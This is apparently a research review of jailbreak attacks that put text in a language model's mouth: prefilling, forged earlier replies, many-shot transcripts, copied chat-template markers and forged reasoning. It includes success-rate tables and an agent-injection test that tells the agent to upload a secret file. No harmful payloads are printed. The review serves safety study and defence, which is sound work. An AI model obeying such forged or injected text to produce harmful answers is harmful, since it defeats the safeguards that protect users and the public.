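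The low rates on the Claude models are harder to interpret. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training, and the number of outright refusals gives that explanation some support. But their own tests on open-weight models show that a low transfer rate can understate a model's vulnerability. Dialogues developed on Llama 3.1 70B worked only 8% of the time on gpt-oss-20B, while a search targeting gpt-oss-20B directly found a successful dialogue for all 50 requests. A search targeting the Claude models might also do much better than 15 to 17.5%, but the study didn't try one.

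## Prefilling: writing the start of the current reply

When an attacker forges an earlier reply, the model still writes its current reply from the start. In the mystery-novel example, the assistant seems to have offered to name the murderer, but the model can still decline because it generates the first word of its answer. With a prefill, the attacker sends the reader's question and also writes the start of the answer, perhaps "The murderer turns out to be", and the model has to continue from there.

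Given a request x and a prefill of k tokens, a model draws its next token from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ), instead of drawing its first token from P(y₁ | x). After a user message u₁, a forged reply â₁ and a new user message u₂, the model draws the first token of a new reply from P(y₁ | u₁, â₁, u₂), so that token can be the start of a refusal.

As a made-up example, suppose a model opens with agreement in 2% of its replies to a certain harmful request, and 90% of those replies go on to give a harmful answer. If it never gives one after opening with a refusal, the request succeeds 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of the time. A prefill containing the agreement raises the 2% to 100%, so the request succeeds 90% of the time. The 90% stays the same because the model computes the same probabilities for the next token whether it produced the opening or someone else typed it.

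The model can still stop and refuse after the prefill, but many models rarely do, because their safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply (shallow alignment). They still seem to detect the harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a model under a prefill attack internally represents the request as harmful just as strongly as it does the requests it refuses.

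### Ordinary uses

Developers use prefills mainly to control the form of an answer. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends them for skipping introductions, enforcing data formats such as JSON, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. In the example from DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the user asks for a sorting program and the prefill opens a Python code block. The request also makes the output stop when the block closes, so the developer gets only code. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, lists similar uses in *Assistant Message Prefilling*.

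Some of these uses now have substitutes. With Anthropic's *structured outputs*, a developer describes the desired format in a schema and gets back JSON that matches it. Such substitutes make it easier for a provider to stop accepting prefills, as Anthropic has done on its newer models.

### Supplying an opening and asking for one

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) showed that partial replies could make Llama 2 and Vicuna give harmful answers without computationally intensive search. Later researchers had a second model revise the prefill after each failure or combined prefills with optimized suffixes.

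Li and colleagues tested whether the opening has to be in the assistant's turn for the attack to work. They sent 520 harmful requests to six commercial models through APIs, with a fixed prefill, an unrelated prefill, or a user message that asked the model to begin with a particular phrase. They also tried prefills that a second model had revised over several rounds. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer, according to a judge model.

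| Model | Opening requested in user message | Unrelated prefill | Fixed prefill | Revised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 6.2% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.2% | 1.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2% | 7.9% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% | 3.5% | 12.1% | 22.7% |

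Supplying the opening of a reply worked far more often than asking the model for one, which almost never worked. This fits the formula, since a model asked for an opening still generates its own first token. The revised prefills also got several attempts per request, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

The low rates on the Claude models may be partly due to a separate filter, rather than to training alone. Li and colleagues suspected such a filter because Claude's answers to the revised prefills often stopped after a few words. Adding revised prefills to an existing attack that rewrites the user's request still raised that attack's success rate from 63.7% to 85.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 37.7% to 76.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and this report later covers their developers' own tests on newer models.

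### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran a much larger test on 50 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Kimi and GLM families. Thirteen were base models, which hadn't had the later training that produces a chat model. The main set of 179 requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers tried 23 prefill strategies, with five variants of each.

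Two judge models scored the answers without access to the prefills. One rated how much an answer would help someone cause harm, and the other labeled it harmful or not. In the main results, an answer counts as a success only if the first judge rates it at least 4 out of 5 and the second labels it harmful.

The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one strategy works. The best-single-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most successful strategy works. If one of two strategies worked only on the first half of the requests and the other only on the second half, the best-single-strategy rate would be 50%, but the any-strategy rate would be 100%.

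The researchers compared the any-strategy rate with a baseline of 115 attempts without a prefill. For the best single strategy, they split those attempts into 23 groups of five and used the best group as the baseline.

| Model | Best group of 5, no prefill | Best single strategy | Any of 115 tries, no prefill | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
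| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prefill in reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prefill in final answer | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

For Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct, nearly all of the success comes from the prefills, because repeating the request 115 times without one rarely worked. For some other models, the any-strategy rate is a poor measure of prefilling's effect. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 93.3% of the requests without a prefill, and prefills raised that only to 98.3%. The effect on this model is clearer in the best-single-strategy comparison, where the rate rose from 67.0% to 93.3%.

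DeepSeek-R1 also looks weak without a prefill on this set of requests, but not on all requests. On a second set of 313, covering subjects such as disinformation and non-violent crime, 115 attempts without a prefill succeeded on only 21.7% of requests, compared with 90.1% with prefills. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), a later study that reuses the 23 strategies, avoids the problem by reporting the probability of compliance with the prefill minus the probability without it.

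The choice of prefill made a large difference. Averaged over six large models, a generic sentence of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, agreement that mentioned the subject on 47.1%, and the best strategy on 73.7%. Prefills with garbled text did poorly. A company that tested its model only with generic agreement could greatly overestimate its safety.

Struppek and colleagues compared model sizes within five families and found that larger models were generally no more resistant. In four families, the any-strategy rate was between about 90% and 100% at every size, so any effect of size would be hard to detect. In the fifth, the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the rate rose with size, from 69.8% for the smallest to 84.4% for the largest. The researchers suggest that this family's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, may explain the exception. But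 GPT-OSS and the full DeepSeek-R1 have the same kind of design, so this explanation seems doubtful.

The success rates for the best single strategy have more room to vary, but they don't show larger models consistently resisting better either. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate fell from 81.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55.3% at 14 billion, then returned to 81.6% at 32 billion. Vega and colleagues had found the larger Llama 2 model somewhat more resistant, with prefills succeeding 66% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 51% on the 13-billion one, but that comparison covers only two models.

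Someone running an open-weight model can also edit its parameters to remove its refusals, or download a copy that someone else has edited. Struppek and colleagues tested such copies of three models, with five attempts per request and no prefill. The copies gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests, roughly as many as prefilling did when success with any strategy counted. When another model compared the quality of the answers, it picked the prefilled ones 87% of the time for GPT-OSS 120B, but those from the edited copies 86% and 92% of the time for the two Qwen3-Next models. Prefilling may therefore add little on some models for people who could use an edited copy anyway.

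### Models that reason first

In their main tests of reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When an attack succeeded, most models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. The researchers still counted this as a success because the material was usually well organized and detailed. That makes sense for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning. On a service that hides the reasoning, the user might see only a refusal.

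However, DeepSeek's API reference, *Chat Completions API*, describes a test feature on its hosted service that lets the sender supply reasoning text along with a prefill.

GPT-OSS 120B resisted prefills in its reasoning better than the other models in the table. Even with all 23 strategies, the attack success rate was 25%, and the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the prefill was in the final answer, every request succeeded with at least one strategy. The baseline was also higher in that setup (29.6% versus 0.6%), so the prefill text accounts for only part of the difference between the two positions.

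Prefilling the final answer also made GPT-OSS 120B less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of a set of 500 math problems, but almost every prefilling strategy lowered that figure by 10 to 54 percentage points. The attack might therefore be less useful to someone who needs help with a hard problem, but the harmful requests that Struppek and colleagues tested needed little reasoning and weren't highly technical.

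The 23 strategies were not adapted to particular models, so a custom prefill can exceed the 25% figure. One prefill written specifically for GPT-OSS 120B succeeded on 92.2% of the requests and lowered the model's score on the math problems by only 4.8 points. The researchers say this prefill didn't take much work. A custom prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy.

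### Prefills and optimized suffixes

GCG searches for a suffix to the user's message that makes an agreeable opening likely. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) compared it with prefills on three small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. For the prefills, they tried three simple variations of the same opening and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. These succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3 8B. GCG, run separately for each request, did little better on Gemma and Llama than sending the request alone, which succeeded less than 7% of the time.

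The whole prefill experiment, including the judging, also took much less computing time, about 7 hours on a data-center processor compared with about 64 for the GCG suffix search.

The size of the gap in success rates is less certain. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis acknowledge that their version of GCG performed at the low end of published results, possibly because it stopped searching early. The published rates they list for an older model, Llama 2 7B, range from 23.7% to 88%.

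Small changes to the opening mattered here too. On Qwen3 8B, the standard opening succeeded 61% of the time, while a version with slightly different formatting succeeded 98% of the time. Gemma was the most resistant model, apparently because it often wrote something close to the agreeable opening and then refused.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also moved the optimized string from the user's message to the start of the assistant's turn. On Llama, the best version of this hybrid succeeded on 71 of 100 requests, 64 percentage points more than ordinary GCG. That gap doesn't by itself show that text is more persuasive in the assistant's turn, because the two searches also aimed at different openings. When they gave the user-side search the hybrid's target, it did about as well as the hybrid on Gemma and much better than before on Qwen, though still worse than the hybrid.

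The paper gives conflicting accounts of Llama. The main text says the user-side attack matched or nearly matched the hybrid once both used the same target, but an appendix says the new target made almost no difference. If the appendix is right, most of the 64-point gap on Llama remains and could be due to position, so the experiment doesn't settle how much position matters for optimized strings.

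### How much to trust the judges

All these figures depend on automated judges, which can err in either direction. On Llama 2 7B, Vega and colleagues' judge counted harmful answers to 66% of the prefilled requests, but one of the researchers read the same answers and counted 91%. The judge appeared to give too much weight to apologetic phrases, even when the model went on to help. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis replaced their first judge because it tended to label an answer as a refusal if the model warned about harm but still complied.

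Li and colleagues used a simple text-matching test alongside their judge model. With the fixed prefill, text matching gave a higher rate than the judge on Gemini 2.0 Flash (66.4% against 48.7%) and a lower one on Gemini 2.0 Pro (28.7% against 36.5%). The gap between the two models was therefore 37.7 percentage points by text matching and 12.2 by the judge.

In the study by Struppek and colleagues, the attack on GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning had a success rate of 40.2% according to one judge and 84.4% according to the other. The 25% figure comes from requiring both judges to agree on the same answer. This requirement lowers the rate even more for Qwen3-Next Thinking, where the best single strategy scored 87.7% with one judge and 97.2% with the other, but only 32.4% when both had to agree. If each judge accepts a different answer, neither answer counts as a success. The stricter rule guards against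 false positives, but it also makes the model look far more resistant than either judge's score alone would.

An answer can be correctly judged harmful and still not work. Vega and colleagues noticed that some successful attacks produced only very general or even incorrect information. Struppek and colleagues didn't check the facts either, but expected most harmful answers to be accurate because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That inference is less convincing for GPT-OSS 120B with a prefilled final answer, because the model got many more math problems wrong in that setup.

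## Imitating the assistant inside a user message

An attacker who can't write in the assistant's turns can still imitate the model's words inside a user message, in three main ways.

In the mystery novel example, a reader could paste in a plain-text transcript of an assistant giving away the endings of other novels, with the speaker's name before each line and the reader's real question at the end. The reader could also copy the chat template's markers, so that the message seems to end partway through and an assistant turn seems to begin. Or the reader could use no speaker names or markers and just add a paragraph that sounds like the model's own reasoning and concludes that revealing the murderer is fine.

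The effect of copied markers depends on how the service processes them. If its software converts them into real markers, the model receives the same input that a genuine history would have produced, so even a model that followed labels perfectly would be fooled. If the software treats them as ordinary characters, the template still labels the whole message as user content. Plain-text transcripts and imitations of the assistant's style always carry the user label.

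### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known transcript attack dates from 2024, after models began to accept much longer inputs. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled these, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and put the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, five invented exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on tasks such as insulting the user and giving violent or deceitful answers. The success rate on requests for harmful help was still rising at almost 70,000 tokens.

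Anil and colleagues also measured how probable a particular harmful answer became after n invented exchanges. The results followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n exchanges)] = Cn⁻ᵅ + K

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly extra exchanges help the attacker, and K is a floor that remains however long the dialogue gets.

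In a made-up example with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the value is 8 after one exchange (a probability of about 0.03%), 2 after 16 exchanges (14%), 1 after 64 (37%) and 0.5 after 256 (61%). A defense that doubles C raises the number of exchanges needed to reach 37% from 64 to 256, which hinders the attack but doesn't prevent it. A defense that halves α raises the number from 64 to 4,096.

Safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start, the less useful of these two effects, but hardly changed α, even when Anil and colleagues trained models on examples of the attack itself. Adding warnings before and after the prompt worked better, cutting the success rate of one set of 205-exchange attacks from 61% to 2%. The researchers didn't test how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

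The attack seems to rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. As the number of examples grew, performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, improved along the same kind of curve as the attack's success rate. Larger models learned faster from the examples, which made them easier to attack. The examples didn't have to cover the subject of the final request, provided they were varied. Examples from several other categories worked for requests about deception, while examples about discrimination alone did not.

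Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes the invented dialogue as part of a single prompt. But the standard version of the attack used the speaker labels the model was trained on, and Anil and colleagues note that it required developer access. It was therefore close to a set of forged replies.

Variants with other labels are better examples of an imitated turn. Anil and colleagues swapped the two speakers' labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". This changed C but not α, and if anything made the attack more effective. As a dialogue went on, the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real ones.

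### Later tests of many-shot attacks

Substitute labels did much worse in a later study. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) attacked Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 invented exchanges, first using the model's real role markers and then made-up speaker labels. An attacker would need such labels if a service removed the real markers from user messages. On three of their four sets of examples, switching to the made-up labels was enough to make the attack fail.

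These results agree with the 2024 paper where the two studies overlap, which is on insults. Anil and colleagues used insults to test alternative labels, and the fourth set here consisted of insults from their data. On that set, extra exchanges helped the attacker at the same rate with either kind of tag. On the other three sets, which consisted of harmful questions, extra exchanges helped less with made-up tags.

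The two studies found different effects of training. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks followed by an appropriate answer. This flattened the curve and practically eliminated successful attacks at 48 exchanges. One possible reason for the difference is that their training attacks contained up to 65 exchanges, compared with at most 10 in the earlier study. Even so, they estimate that attacks on one set of questions would start working again at about 256 exchanges.

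The power law may not hold for every model. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that on open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters, adding exchanges did not consistently make the attack more effective. The researchers suggest that small models retain less of a long input. Their improved version of the attack, with 64 exchanges, still succeeded more than 60% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Copying the template's markers

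Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Context Injection on Interactive Large Language Models*, assumed an attacker who can send only one user message and knows nothing about the model or its template. They first tested whether a model would mistake injected text for its own earlier reply. They held a short, harmless conversation with the model, sent a message containing a second, invented conversation, and then asked the model to repeat its most recent reply. The injection had worked if the model repeated the invented reply instead of the real one.

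An automated search found marker-like text that passed this test up to 98% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 92% on Llama 3 8B. The markers didn't have to match the model's own. GPT-3.5 accepted the invented reply 88% of the time with OpenAI's markers and 96% with Vicuna's markers, which use ordinary words as speaker labels. OpenAI's service returned an error when it detected its own reserved markers in a message, but such a filter doesn't stop substitute markers.

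Even when a model accepted the text as an earlier reply, however, it often did not comply. The table compares the retrieval test with attacks in which the invented reply agrees to a harmful request. In the last column, the attacker also replaced sensitive words with neutral symbols.

| Model | Repeated the invented reply | Complied with plain request | Complied after invented agreement | Complied after invented agreement with disguised words |
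|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 96.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 89% | 5.6% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| InternLM 7B | 82% | 6.2% | 73.3% | 93.7% |

On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, invented agreement alone almost never succeeded. The retrieval test used harmless text, so it shows that these models could confuse an invented reply with a real one, but not that the confusion would override a refusal. Disguising the words without the invented agreement succeeded 92.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 72.5% on Llama 2 13B. Adding the agreement raised these rates by about 5 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

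These compliance figures count any answer without a standard refusal phrase. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful, the rates were lower by less than 6 points on average.

They also compared the injected conversation with a role-play prompt that contained the same dialogue but openly asked the model to continue it. Without disguised words, the injected version did better on three of four models, including Vicuna 13B (92% against 77%) and ChatGLM2 6B (91% against 39%). InternLM 7B was the exception, at 73% against 82%. Who appeared to have written the dialogue therefore seems to have mattered on some of these models, all of which are small and now old.

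### The Dialogue Injection Attack

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a slightly better-equipped attacker, who has either a developer interface that accepts earlier replies or a chat website and knowledge of the model's template. On the website, the attacker would type the template's markers into a message to create false turns. The paper also describes a way to identify the template when a service uses a public one. In tests on three open-weight models, this method picked the right template from two candidates about 90% of the time within ten queries.

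The first version of the attack imitates prefilling, for attackers who can't prefill the model's reply directly. The attacker invents an earlier reply that has begun to answer the harmful request, then asks the model to continue it. The second version gives the model a word-replacement task to complete first, so that the harmful part comes later in its reply. In both versions, the attacker also inserts new system instructions and invented exchanges in which the assistant promises not to refuse.

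The table gives success rates for a single attempt at each of 520 harmful requests, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 2.

| Model | Continuing an invented reply | Word-replacement task first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% |

With up to ten attempts, and a reworded request after each failure, the attack reached 89% on Llama 3.1 8B and 82% on GPT-4o.

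Meng and colleagues ran these tests through programming interfaces, so the figures don't show how often the attack would work on a real chat website. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the invented replies. Removing the new system instructions cut the first version's success rate from 57.1% to 1% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 90.6% to 86.9% on Gemma 2 9B.

Meng and colleagues suspect that the drop from 57.1% on Llama 3 8B to zero on Llama 3.1 8B occurred because the developer had trained the newer model to resist prefilling. If so, the training was narrow, because Dotsinski and Eustratiadis later found that actual prefills still worked on the same model. The model may have learned to reject imitated replies inside a user message without becoming much harder to mislead about what it has said.

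### Role probes

Transcripts and copied markers explicitly label who is supposed to be speaking. Ye and colleagues studied text that sounds like the model but has no such labels. To measure how models interpret it, they built role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to each token.

A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be hard to interpret. Text labeled as reasoning usually sounds like reasoning too, so the probe might learn to recognize the style instead of the label. Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing each passage of ordinary web text under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The wording was identical in all five copies, so the probe could distinguish them only by how the label had changed the model's internal activity.

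For each layer of a model, they fitted a logistic regression to the activations of the tokens in these passages, leaving out the labels themselves. Given the activation hₜ at token t, the probe returns a probability for every role. A token's reasoning score, for example, is

P(reasoning | hₜ).

They then applied the probes on gpt-oss-20B to a conversation about growing tomatoes. They scored it with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole conversation inside a single user message.

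| Text and score | Correct labels | No labels | All labeled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Model's answers, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The first column checks the method, since the probes had never seen a conversation during training. The last column shows the situation an attacker creates, in which all the text carries the user label. The reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, and the model's answers scored 92% as assistant text and 1% as user text. The style of the text influenced the model's internal representation far more than the label did.

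That is only one conversation on one model. In a larger test, Ye and colleagues put 200 conversations under a tool label and ran them through four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Text in the model's own style still got average assistant scores of 85% to 98%.

### From internal confusion to harmful answers

A high assistant or reasoning score doesn't prove that a model will act on the text. To test whether models do, Ye and colleagues had another model write short passages in the target's reasoning style, each concluding that a harmful request was allowed. They tried each of 313 requests once, sending the request and passage together as one user message.

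The six target models, all from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the requests when the requests came alone or with standard jailbreaks. The forged reasoning raised the success rate to over 80% on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models. The attack also worked on models from other developers, including GLM-4.6 (92%) and Kimi K2 (84%).

Some passages claimed that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin, and these succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Style mattered much more than the quality of the argument. When Ye and colleagues had the passages rewritten in ordinary prose with the same argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

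The researchers also removed individual features of the style. Changing the clipped sentences to normal prose cut the success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing one common two-word phrase cut it to 42%. Changing the pronouns only lowered it to 58%. The paper attributes these figures to gpt-oss-20B, but its main results put the success rate on that model above 80%, so the relative sizes of the drops are more useful than the exact rates.

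The probes help explain the effect of style. On gpt-oss-20B, the forged passages averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewriting the passages lowered their score to 29%. When Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts by this score, the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest-scoring group 90%. Half of the attempts used rewritten passages, so this trend partly reflects the difference between the two versions. It is still good evidence that a model obeys a text more often when it mistakes the text's source.

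In a separate test, Ye and colleagues hid a command in web pages that an agent was reading. The command was always to upload a secret file, but the researchers surrounded it with 212 different framing texts, some of which stated that it came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest user scores and 70% when it had the highest. The scores still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role named in the framing text.

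These attacks imitate the model's reasoning or the user's instructions. Ye and colleagues measured how models represent imitated answers, but they didn't test whether these answers make models less likely to refuse. The closest evidence comes from studies that moved forged replies into a user message. This made the attack slightly weaker in one study but much weaker in two others.

Role confusion might also help explain many-shot jailbreaking. In the forged passages, the reasoning score started low and rose as the model read on. Ye and colleagues suggest that a long transcript could build confusion in the same way, though they didn't test this. Their explanation would fit the earlier finding that unfamiliar speaker labels gradually come to resemble real ones inside the model.

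### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected plain-text transcripts

However, an informal test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, seems to show that style doesn't always outweigh labels. The tester gave the model 100 fabricated exchanges, followed by questions about hazardous biology. The model declined only 1.5% of the questions when the exchanges used the real user and assistant fields of the developer interface, but 100% when they were plain text with typed speaker names. If style had outweighed labels here, the two formats should have produced similar results.

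Ye and colleagues draw a distinction that may resolve this. A model can resist an imitated turn because it correctly identifies the text's source, or because it has learned to recognize a familiar attack. Long plain-text transcripts were already familiar, since Anthropic had described many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024 and said it had put mitigations in place. The tester also recalled earlier experiments in which the model accused the user of trying to trick it by making it look as though it had complied.

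Training against this pattern could therefore explain both findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would refuse a typed transcript because it looks like a known attack, even if the model is generally poor at tracking who wrote what. The forged reasoning would succeed because it was a new attack when Ye and colleagues tested it, and they expected later safety training to teach models to spot it. Neither experiment tested this explanation, though it is consistent with Llama 3.1's resistance to one arrangement of invented turns but not to actual prefills.

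Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also be better at tracking roles than the four open-weight models that Ye and colleagues probed. Or something outside the model may have intervened, since Anthropic reported more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model than with fine-tuning. The two experiments also used different attacks, one with a hundred example answers and the other with a single passage of reasoning. The informal test covered one model and one subject, with no comparison without the fabricated exchanges.

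A better test would keep the transcript's content the same and gradually make its layout less familiar. If the model relies on a memorized pattern, it should refuse less often as the layout changes, but the layout shouldn't matter much if the model correctly attributes the text to the user.

The 1.5% figure for real role fields is the more worrying of the two, because a fabricated history arrives through the same fields as a genuine one. A developer can train a model to discount transcripts typed into a user message, since a normal conversation rarely contains a hundred of them. Ye and colleagues point out a similar problem with forged reasoning. If a model learns to discount text that sounds like its own reasoning but can't identify where the text came from, it also has to discount the reasoning it really produced.

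## Why text attributed to the model weakens refusal

Forged replies, prefills and imitated turns all attribute text to the model that it didn't write, but they may not weaken refusal for the same reason. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first, asymmetric training, is that training makes models cautious about what users write but not about text in their own turns. The second, shallow alignment, is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which makes the opening the weak point. The third, continuation, is that a language model extends the text it is given, so text already heading toward a harmful answer makes that answer more likely. When that text comes from earlier in the conversation, researchers often call the effect priming.

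More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prefill | Forged earlier reply | Same text moved into a user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric training | Works | Works | Works much less well |
| Shallow alignment | Works | Works poorly, because the model starts a new reply | Works poorly, for the same reason |
| Continuation and priming | Works | Works if the text leads toward the harmful answer | Works about as well as a forged reply |

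### Asymmetric training

Duan and Qian offer the first explanation. Safety training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations, many of which pair a harmful user message with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to a prompt, people rank them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Most of the harmful text in both stages comes from users.

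Duan and Qian argue that the model learns to refuse harmful text under the user label, but not to correct harmful text that someone else has put under its own label. The assistant turns in its training data are examples of good behavior, so it also learns to trust them. They compare the result to source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from.

Their paper doesn't test this. A direct test would count how often unsafe assistant text appears in a company's training data, or change how often it appears and retrain the model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give reasons to expect few such examples, though they don't count them either. People writing sample conversations wouldn't naturally write a reply that starts helping with a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores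 the model on replies it wrote itself, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

Both reasons apply to the reply the model is currently writing. They support the asymmetry for prefills, but give little evidence of how often training conversations contain an unsafe reply in an earlier turn.

Removing the assistant label is another test of the explanation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, researchers at Microsoft took five successful Crescendo conversations and put each history, including the model's replies, into a single user message. They used a classifier to estimate how many tokens of the final harmful answer Llama 3 8B represented as harmful. The results were nearly identical with and without the assistant labels, and the single-message version generally still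 worked as an attack. The researchers concluded that the models don't give assistant messages more weight than user messages with the same content.

That is evidence against asymmetric training, but it comes from only five conversations, and two of the studies of forged replies described earlier found that moving the text into a user message made the attack much weaker. Removing the assistant label also may not remove the model's trust in the text. If models often infer who wrote a text from its style, a reply pasted into a user message can still pass for the model's own.

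### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained chat models with the base models they came from, one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests, obtained a harmful answer to each from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed the answers to both models. At each position k they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token are:

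D(k) = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. As a made-up example, suppose the first token has only two options, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the base model gives the refusal token a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 95%, the divergence is about 2.0 (using natural logarithms). If, further into a harmful answer, the base model splits 50–50 between two tokens and the chat model splits 52–48, the divergence is below 0.001.

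For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. This alone isn't conclusive, since text tends to become more predictable as it goes on, which could bring any two models' predictions closer together. But Qi and colleagues also tested the chat models' behavior by giving them the first k tokens of a harmful answer and letting them continue. As k increased, the share of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

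They also ran the reverse experiment, starting the base models' replies with a few words of refusal. The share of requests that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% for the Llama base model and 85.4% for the Gemma base model to between 1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. A model with no safety training can therefore look fairly safe if something makes it open with a refusal, and safety training can make a model look safe just by teaching it to open that way. The Llama chat model opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to these requests.

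Later papers try to explain why training takes the shortcut. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes hₜ for the harm one should expect from a reply, given its first t tokens. He proves that the training signal at position t is the average of

Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. If the choice of token makes no difference to the expected harm, the covariance is zero and training changes nothing at that position. In the mystery-novel example, once a reply has named the murderer, the ending is spoiled whatever comes next. Training that only penalizes spoilers has no reason to prefer one later word over another.

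A typical prefill stops before harm is certain. After "The murderer turns out to be", the model could still decline to give a name, so harm is certain only if the model always goes on to give one. The proof therefore needs something like Qi and colleagues' observation that a model rarely reaches such openings in training and so rarely learns to refuse after them.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that once a reply has begun with a refusal, the base model already expects the refusal to continue, so training teaches it little about the later tokens. Their proof assumes that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but stayed well short of certainty, so the proof describes an idealized case. *Rethinking Deep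 Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to weaker training signals at later positions.

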